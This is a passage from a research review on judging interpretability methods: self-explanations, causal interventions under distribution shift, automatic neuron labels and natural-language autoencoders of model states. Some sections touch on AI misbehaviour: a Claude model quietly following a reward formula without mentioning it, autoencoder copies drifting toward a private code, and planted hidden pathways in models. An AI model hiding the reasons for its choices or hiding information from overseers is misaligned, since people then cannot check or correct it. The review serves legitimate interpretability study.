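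Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of it could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which an outside model never sees. But the Gemma 3 models don't write out such reasoning, and their own explanations still did slightly better than an outside model's. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason didn't consistently increase the advantage. GPT-5.2's advantage was largest, at 8.9 points, when it did no reasoning, although that estimate is imprecise.

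These results make it unlikely that the written reasoning is the only cause, but they don't show that models observe their own processing. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignation will tend to use that association in its predictions and mention it when asked for reasons, and it could do both without access to how it reached a particular answer. The outside models had different associations, and they explained their own answers without having studied the target model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. To test that, they would need to let the outside model study many of the target model's answers before it wrote an explanation.

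The larger, shared part of the gain can also be interpreted in more than one way. Models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms or salaries in similar ways, so one model's reasons can be true of another. In that case, the shared part is information about the target model, though not specific to that model. But some of it may come from reading any argument for the first answer. Predictors without explanations expected the answer to change too often, and an argument for that answer could correct this even if its reasons were false. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities, because the replacement explanation argues for the same answer. Someone looking for an unusual bias in one model should care most about the few points of gain that only the model's own explanation provides.

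### Weak predictors gain more

If an explanation mostly supplies knowledge or reasoning that the predictor lacks, stronger predictors should benefit less from it, and they do. In the study by Hong and Roth, the weaker predictor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about twice as much as GPT-4.1, but most of this difference comes from how often each declined to make a forecast. Averaged over the seven kinds of question, reading GPT-4's chains of thought raised the share of forecasts attempted from 52 to 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 64 to 81 per cent for GPT-4.1. When they attempted a forecast, both predictors were right about 84 per cent of the time without explanations and about 86 per cent of the time with them.

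The stronger predictors that Mayne and colleagues used also gained less from explanations. These predictors had to forecast every answer, so declining to forecast can't explain the smaller gain. A strong predictor can supply more of the general knowledge itself, so a gain that persists with one is better evidence that the explanations contain information about the target model.

Predictors can also *anchor* on the target model's first answer, that is, repeat it as their forecast for the new question. Explanations generally reduced anchoring most when the first answer was wrong, which Hong and Roth treat as a correction. But the predictor has to forecast the target model's answer, and the model may well repeat its mistake. If an explanation helps the predictor spot the error and forecast the right answer, the predictor may only have got better at the task itself. A drop in anchoring is useful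 only if the target model changes its answer in the same cases.

### Do model predictors stand in for people?

Even if a language model learns something from an explanation, a person may not. In the study by Hong and Roth, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people stayed at about 60 per cent when both had explanations. Coin tosses would agree with people about half the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with people about 57 per cent of the time in both conditions. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people ranged from 82 per cent on questions with added facts to 30 per cent on questions with a changed premise.

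Hase and colleagues checked T5 against people by making 600 sets of forecasts themselves. They agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked in 78 per cent of cases, but agreed less often about whether it helped. In 159 cases, T5 forecast the output wrongly without the explanation and correctly with it. The same was true of the researchers in only 50 of those cases. In the others, they could often forecast the output from the input alone. T5 was better than people at forecasting models' answers but worse at forecasting people's.

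Two language models can also respond very differently to the same explanations. In the reading test, the gain from Llama's most influential sentences was 16.9 points when GPT-5 mini was the predictor, but only 3.9 when DeepSeek-R1 was. The gain from Llama's written reasoning fell less, from 24.0 points to 17.9. The two predictors gave identical forecasts 53 per cent of the time after reading the reasoning, but only 14 per cent after reading the reworded evidence.

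ConSim presents language models as an approximation of human predictors that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth running, which seems a reasonable use. They can compare far more explanations than people can, but their gains from explanations aren't good estimates of how much people would benefit.

### Training a student model

Researchers can train a new model on explanations instead of showing them to a finished one. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to applying to graduate school. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, with or without the committee's reasons, and then tries to forecast its decisions on new applications. In their method, two versions of a "student" model learn to imitate a "teacher" from examples. Only one version also gets explanations during training, and neither gets them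 during the test. The difference in their accuracy measures the value of the explanations.

Withholding explanations during the test prevents some forms of cheating. For instance, an explanation method might highlight the first word of a text whenever the output is negative and the second word whenever it is positive. A predictor that saw the highlighting during the test could decode the output, but a student can't, because the test texts have no highlighting. A student can also train on thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's participants could study only 16 or 32.

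Pruthi and colleagues first checked the method with film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their verdicts. They used the highlighting in two ways. In one, they trained the student's *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word, to match the highlighted words. In the other, they trained the student to predict the highlighting as a second task.

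| Student's training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Also predicts the highlighting | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention matched to the highlighting | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

Highlighting from the attention method made 600 reviews about as useful as 1,200 without highlighting. But at 600 reviews, the gain from the same highlighting was either 6 points or zero, depending on how the student used it.

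Pruthi and colleagues then compared seven automatic methods for highlighting influential words. The teacher's own attention and integrated gradients were the most useful, and LIME was among the least useful. The rankings were fairly consistent across different kinds of student. In Hase and Bansal's study of people, LIME clearly helped only with income records, not film reviews. Students that learn by adjusting their attention may benefit more from explanations taken from the teacher's attention. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the student and how it learns from explanations.

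The reading study also included a student test, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The table compares the percentage-point gains in exact matches from showing explanations to GPT-5 mini and from training the student on them.

| Explanation | Llama: shown to predictor | Llama: used to train student | Mistral: shown to predictor | Mistral: used to train student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
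| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

The influential sentences no longer helped. Since the student could read the passage during the test, this result fits the suspicion that those sentences had helped GPT-5 mini mainly by giving it part of the text. For Mistral, the reasons written after the answer became slightly more useful than the reasoning written before it.

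Reasoning written before the answer still helped the student, and the student couldn't copy an answer from an explanation during the test. But practice at reasoning through passages could make a small model a better reader, and a better reader will agree more often with any competent target model. Training one student on Llama's reasoning and another on Qwen's, then testing both on Llama's answers, would show how much of the gain is specific to Llama.

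## Do causal accounts of a model's internals forecast its behaviour on shifted inputs?

A causal account of a network's internals specifies which intermediate quantities the network computes, where it stores them and how they determine the output. Such an account can be precise enough to calculate forecasts from, without a person or language model interpreting it. Researchers usually check these accounts by intervening on the network while it processes familiar inputs. A few have also tested whether the accounts help predict how a model behaves when the inputs change.

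### Matching a causal account to a network

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use a simple task as an example in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. A language model has to say whether an item's price falls within a range, such as whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10. Researchers match a causal account to the network in four steps:

1. They propose a small causal model of the task. In this one, the network checks whether the price is above the lower limit, checks whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes if both checks come out true.
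2. They look for the part of the network's internal state that holds the result of each check.
3. They carry out interchange interventions, copying that part of the state from one question's run into another's.
4. They work out the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these swaps that give the answer the causal model predicts.

Suppose the network correctly outputs yes for a $7 item and no for a $3 item when the range is $5 to $10. If the tester copies the result of the lower-limit check from the $3 run into the $7 run, the causal model predicts that the answer will change to no. Copying the result of that check from a $12 run instead should leave the answer at yes, because $12 is also above the lower limit. If the answer changed to no in this second test, the copied state would have to contain something besides the result of the lower-limit check.

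Networks often spread a quantity across many units, so the second step can be difficult. Huang and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which treats the internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions and looks for the directions that carry the quantity. The swap changes the state only along those directions:

new state = state on input A − A's part along the directions + B's part along the directions

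The method adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the price task, the best places to find the two checks were at the position of the item's price in the input, around layers 8 to 10 for the lower limit and 11 to 12 for the upper limit. Huang and colleagues also saw signs that the network took a shortcut when the price was below the lower limit, answering "no" without checking the upper limit.

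### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang and colleagues then tested whether these internal variables could help predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, would answer correctly. Besides the price task, the model had to pick the right one of two names in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend it didn't know the Harry Potter books. The researchers made two changes to each task that shouldn't affect the right answer but made the model less accurate. Adding typos to the price questions, for instance, lowered its accuracy from 96 to 80 per cent.

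They call their main method "counterfactual simulation", a name also used for a different test, in which a predictor forecasts the output for an edited input. In their method, the target model first answers the shifted question. The researchers take the state that should hold a causal variable from that run and copy it into runs on familiar questions that the model answered correctly. They then check how often the target model gives the answers that the causal model predicts. If it does so for most of the familiar questions, it probably worked out the variable in its usual way on the shifted question, so its answer to that question is more likely to be right.

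The researchers compared this swapping method with the model's confidence in its own output and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on internal states. Most of the probes learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Another method, value probing, measures how clearly the internal state matches one of the causal variable's usual values. The table gives each method's score on the price task. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

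| Method | Familiar questions | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last word-piece of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Swapping causal variables | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probes, including the one that read the causal variables, did best on familiar questions but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Reading the causal variables was therefore not enough to keep a probe accurate. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn any pattern that separates them in the familiar data, including patterns that disappear under a shift. The swapping method needs no examples of wrong answers, and it tests whether the variable still has its expected effect.

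Swapping was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts, and its average score was about 14 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage varied a lot between tasks, as these five other shifts show.

| Task and shift | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe on the last word-piece | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city: both worked examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
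| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The causal account of picking a name covers the whole task, and swapping was almost perfect there. The exam questions range from algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format. For these questions, the account covers only how the model selects an option, which probably explains the smaller advantage.

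The researchers also varied the severity of the shift in the city task by changing which country the cities in the prompt's two worked examples came from. The model's accuracy fell from 89 per cent with examples from Vietnam to 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. Over the same range, the score for the best version of the confidence method fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while the score for swapping stayed at 0.93.

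These results are good evidence that causal variables can help predict errors under a shift, but the prediction is narrower than in most forecasting tests. The method needs the model's internal state on the shifted question, and usually its answer too, so it can't flag a doubtful answer before the model runs. It also predicts only whether the answer is right, and checking one answer takes a lot of compute because the model has to be run on many familiar questions.

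The method also requires a causal account of the task. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research, and they acknowledge that their search assumes the network represents each variable along straight directions. They tested other models on the city task, but only with familiar questions. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, swapping scored 0.877 and the best version of the confidence method scored 0.649. They didn't try swapping on a 70-billion-parameter model because doing so required too much computing power.

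### Causes that don't predict errors

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the internal states with the highest interchange intervention accuracy were the best at predicting correct answers. In general they were, but the relationship did not hold near the top of the scale, where some states in early layers had almost perfect intervention scores but predicted correctness poorly.

The researchers think this is because the network computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always read the item's price correctly but sometimes make a mistake when comparing it with the limits. Swapping the price between two runs would change the answer as expected, so the state that holds the price would do well on the intervention test. But the price would be just as accurate before a wrong answer as before a right one, so checking it would not help detect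 the mistake.

To predict errors, researchers therefore need a variable that affects the answer and that the network sometimes gets wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two internal states do about equally well on interventions, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

### Accounts that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify part of a network before they interpret it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by comparing the outputs of small networks with those of copies with one part simplified. Checking whether the output stays the same after such a change is a kind of intervention test, and repeating the check on new kinds of input makes it a forecasting test.

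The networks had two layers and learned to predict which type of bracket should close next in a string. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". The original networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75 per cent accurate on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

The researchers simplified the second layer's attention, which determines which earlier brackets the network draws on. One simplified copy of the network kept only the few dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in its internal states on training strings. With four dimensions, the copy made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often failed where the original succeeded, so someone using the copy to forecast the original would have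 expected far too many errors. Another version, which replaced each internal state with the average of a group of similar states, also worked less well on new arrangements and depths.

Another simplification caused errors in the other direction. The original network gives most of its attention to one bracket and spreads the rest over others. When the researchers made a copy that attends only to the highest-scoring bracket, it closely matched the original except on deeper strings, where it did slightly better. A forecast based on this copy would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. This simplification didn't depend on the training strings, so the problem isn't limited to methods that summarise familiar data.

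Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified copies matched the originals less well on more deeply nested Java and on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, as bracket matching does, than for predictions that many nearby clues support.

A part of a network can also matter much more on new inputs than on familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. A network could classify the training strings equally well by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which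 has matching counts but incorrect nesting. Attention patterns on familiar strings helped the researchers predict which rule a network would follow on such strings.

Li and colleagues then forced the networks to spread their attention evenly over all the earlier symbols. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on the new ones. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24 across the networks. They suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate for the damage on familiar strings but not on new ones. A tester who intervened only on familiar strings could have wrongly concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

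### Can a swap work for the wrong reason?

A swap can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use the swapped state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three internal units and outputs whatever number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect.

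| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 swapped in from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with a swap along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps change the output from 1 to 5. Swapping unit 3 works because that unit carries the input to the output. In the other swap, only unit 1 makes the two runs differ along the chosen direction, but the swap adds the difference to units 1 and 2 equally. This gives unit 2 a value of 2, which no real input can produce, and that value changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, because the intervention creates a pathway that the network doesn't use on its own.

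Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John hands something over, the model should predict that Mary receives it. Earlier research suggested that the model tracks which name came first, and that one component in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They still found a direction in that component along which a swap removed an average of 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Swapping the component's entire state slightly strengthened the preference, which is hard to explain if the component normally carries this information.

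A direction in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, gave a much more convincing result. Swapping along it made the model choose the wrong name 74.8 per cent of the time, or 63.1 per cent after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that illusions are less likely in the residual stream. Huang and colleagues took all their internal states from it, so this particular criticism is less of a threat to their results.

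In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object that the check for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input, but part of the unit 3 direction lies in the space of changes that can't affect the output. If a tester removes that part and swaps the rest, the output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this standard the genuine pathway looks like an illusion too.

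This objection weakens the check but doesn't make the two swaps equivalent, since only one of them gives unit 2 an impossible value. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because choosing different coordinates would reverse the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real network, the same change of coordinates would have to mix the states of separate components.

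Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The swap in the layer 8 component made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, so anyone using interchange intervention accuracy would have concluded they had found nothing. They point out that a preference can halve without noticeably changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would be enough to change it.

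In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues swapped facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way might only force one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on new pairs, which would expose this problem.

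The two groups agree that swaps can activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues consider this an interesting fact about the network and reject the word "illusion". For forecasting, though, it matters whether real inputs ever activate these pathways. If none do, an account of the pathways describes what the network could do under intervention, which may be of little use in predicting what it will do on the next input.

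*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common intervention techniques, and its results suggest that interventions often produce unusual internal states. To see how this can happen, suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of a state on the right edge with the vertical position of one on the top edge gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway.

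In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how often swaps exploit them. The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the result changed. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" for a person in the sentence. In models with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successful swaps on this task worked mainly through those pathways.

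These high figures show that the search readily uses hidden pathways if they exist, but Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have strong effects. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps relied on units with activity outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was a possible exception. When the researchers kept the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30 per cent of its successes on matching verbs to subjects seemed to depend on such activity. The problem appears to be rare in most of these models under normal use, although the test can miss a pathway whose units each stay within their natural range but are unusual in combination.

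Liu and Chen also found that measuring a swapped state's distance from natural states is a poor way to catch the problem. On the "he" or "she" task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway. A better method was to restrict later activity to its natural range and check whether the swap's effect survived.

### Testing mechanisms under shift

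Several researchers now argue that a causal account should have to predict behaviour on shifted inputs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism while breaking any shortcut that could produce the same outputs. For a loan model that supposedly uses income, this could mean testing it on data where income and home ownership no longer go together. Huang and colleagues' changes of currency and wording only partly meet this standard. The changes leave the task intact, but the team didn't choose them to rule out a particular rival explanation.

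Biderman and colleagues also note that most studies of mechanisms examine only one model, often at one stage of training. They cite evidence that the general mechanism for a task can stay the same while the neurons involved change considerably. A forecast based on the general mechanism may therefore apply to more models than one based on particular neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even if disabling part of a network suppresses a behaviour on the test set, the account of the network this supports can fail on shifted inputs. The paper proposes using the theory of causal inference to work out in advance when a finding should carry over.

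Nobody seems to have directly replicated Huang and colleagues' shifted tests on a larger model yet. The closest successor is a competition that Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. Entrants get an olympiad-level maths problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still answer correctly when the problem changes in a specified way. For example, one problem asks for a length in a triangle, and a short program generates versions with different side lengths and calculates their answers. The organisers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight strong reasoning models.

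This is harder than Huang and colleagues' task, because entrants have to make the forecast without seeing how the model responds to the changed problem. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's internal state was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning, 69 per cent. Both figures varied widely between rounds of testing, and neither method used a causal account of how the model solves the problems.

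## Does a label that predicts a neuron's activity say what the neuron does?

Causal accounts like these cover one task at a time, and a researcher has to propose each one. To describe a whole network, researchers have used language models to write a short label for every part of it. They usually score the labels with an unusual forecasting test, in which the predictor forecasts a part's activity from its label instead of forecasting the network's output.

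### How automatic labelling works

A *neuron* is a unit that produces one number, its *activation*, for each word or word-piece the network reads. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the roughly 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers find passages that strongly activate the neuron.
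2. GPT-4 reads these passages, with the neuron's activation beside each word-piece, and writes a label such as "days of the week".
3. GPT-4 reads the label and a set of passages without activations, and predicts the activation at each word-piece.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the label's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means they show no such relationship.

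Other researchers later used the same approach on the *features* found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state into a few active components from a large dictionary. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one of Meta's Llama models, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

As Šekrst and Geld recount, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that a label can score well whether it describes what a neuron does or only something correlated with it. A label with a high score may therefore fail to predict the neuron's activity when the data change. For example, the labels "doctor" and "male" would get the same score on the original data for the translation neuron that Lee and colleagues imagine. Bills and colleagues also noticed that their labels were often too broad.

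### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels. Only about 1,700 of the 300,000 labels had scores of at least 0.8, and the researchers drew their sample from these.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. They then calculated two measures:

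precision = covered inputs that activate the neuron ÷ all covered inputs

recall = covered inputs that activate the neuron ÷ all inputs that activate the neuron

On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the inputs its label covered (precision), and its label covered only 50% of the inputs that activated it (recall). For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday. Another, whose label was about reflexive pronouns, was active for "themselves" but not for "herself".

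The labels did contain some information. They averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, whereas the original scores were meant to reflect a neuron's strongest activations. Some inputs the labels missed may have activated the neuron only weakly.

Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The mistake affects the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The label will therefore nearly always look perfect, even though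 it is wrong about "2001".

Some labels are also too vague to give a definite forecast. For example, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" does not make clear whether the neuron should be active for 1995. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, since its meaning is fixed.

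### Changing the labelled neurons

A label could predict a neuron's activity perfectly even if that neuron had no effect on the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues therefore also used interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

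They ran tests like this on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They chose which neurons to swap by the scores of their labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels produced the predicted change in the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Only the labels about numbers did better. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the concept had much larger effects on every task. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the labels to decide which neurons to edit might as well choose at random.

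Part of the problem is that single neurons have little effect. The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Even in the first layer, it took the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked a concept to produce 80 per cent of the effect. A perfectly accurate label for one neuron could therefore fail this test. But this doesn't fully explain the labels' poor results, because groups of the same size had much larger effects when the researchers chose them by activation, though that method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves.

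### Labels based on effects

Labels written from the passages that activate a neuron describe what the neuron responds to, but not its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, which later layers read. For example, a neuron might be active inside brackets and make a closing bracket more likely. The label "text inside brackets" would predict when the neuron is active, but predicting what happens when someone increases its activation would require a label like "closes brackets".

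*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes giving labels both an input-based score, which measures how well a label predicts what activates the feature, and an output-based score, which measures how well it describes the feature's effect on the text the model produces. In the bracket example, each label could do well on one score and badly on the other. The paper also introduces two methods for writing labels based on a feature's effect on the output.

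Labels that combined the two new methods with the usual one consistently did best on both scores. The output-based labels were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and combining them sometimes revealed a meaning that neither had alone. The researchers argue that the label should describe the output when someone wants to steer a model by increasing a feature.

Shone and Dunlap recently had more success with neurons in open models by choosing them based on the passages that activated them, their automatic labels and a readout of their effects. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. The results suggest that neurons can be useful units when both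 their inputs and outputs are considered. They don't show that automatic labels are accurate for most neurons, because the researchers selected these neurons for these purposes.

### Turning an internal state into text and back

A label has to fit a neuron or feature across many inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead explain one internal state at a time. Their method uses two modified copies of the target model:

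1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its internal state at one word-piece, usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives this state in place of a word and writes a description, usually four or five short passages.
3. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original state.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to make them more accurate.

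The score is the share of the variation in the states that the reconstructions recover:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than guessing the average state every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

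A description can score well without being readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers had another Claude model read passages and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, then penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

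The descriptions still contain many false claims. One correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they were about a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred across neighbouring word-pieces rather than appearing once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, even though the reconstructions improved.

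Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained information they expected to find in the states. Results improved during training, but sometimes only a little. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. They note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the results can't show how much a description would help a predictor that had already read the input.

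### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct a state while still being wrong about what the state does. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state, in which case deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged.

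Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. The score would rise if the false claim brought the reconstruction closer to the original state. But the original claim and the false one imply different changes in the model's output if someone altered the state, so altering it could show which claim is wrong.

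In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, which seems to favour the method. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that descriptions therefore score well for being close to the right state, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closer. The experiment tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about the model's own processing.

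The best reply comes from experiments in which the researchers edited a description and used it to change the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its state at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's state:

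new state = original state + strength × (edited reconstruction − original reconstruction)

They rescaled the difference according to the chosen strength. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model, although a similar replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located its planning.

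Since the edit contained the words "mouse" and "house", it might simply have made those words more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its state. They take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward, and that this belief affected its choice.

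Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but they point out that adding the edited difference could work like adding a new instruction to the prompt. The state might therefore be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. They also note that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. A description that identified the same state but gave it the wrong role could have scored just as well.

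This seems right about the score, but the experiment supports the description more than the score alone could, because the answers changed in the predicted direction after the edit. However, a random change of state is a weak comparison. Comparing the edit with equally meaningful changes based on false descriptions of the same state would be more informative. The result is also fragile, since the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

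Šekrst and Geld propose making this kind of check routine. A tester would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the tester can use the difference to steer the model and compare the result with what the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld would also report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and mark claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

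### When no one can check the description

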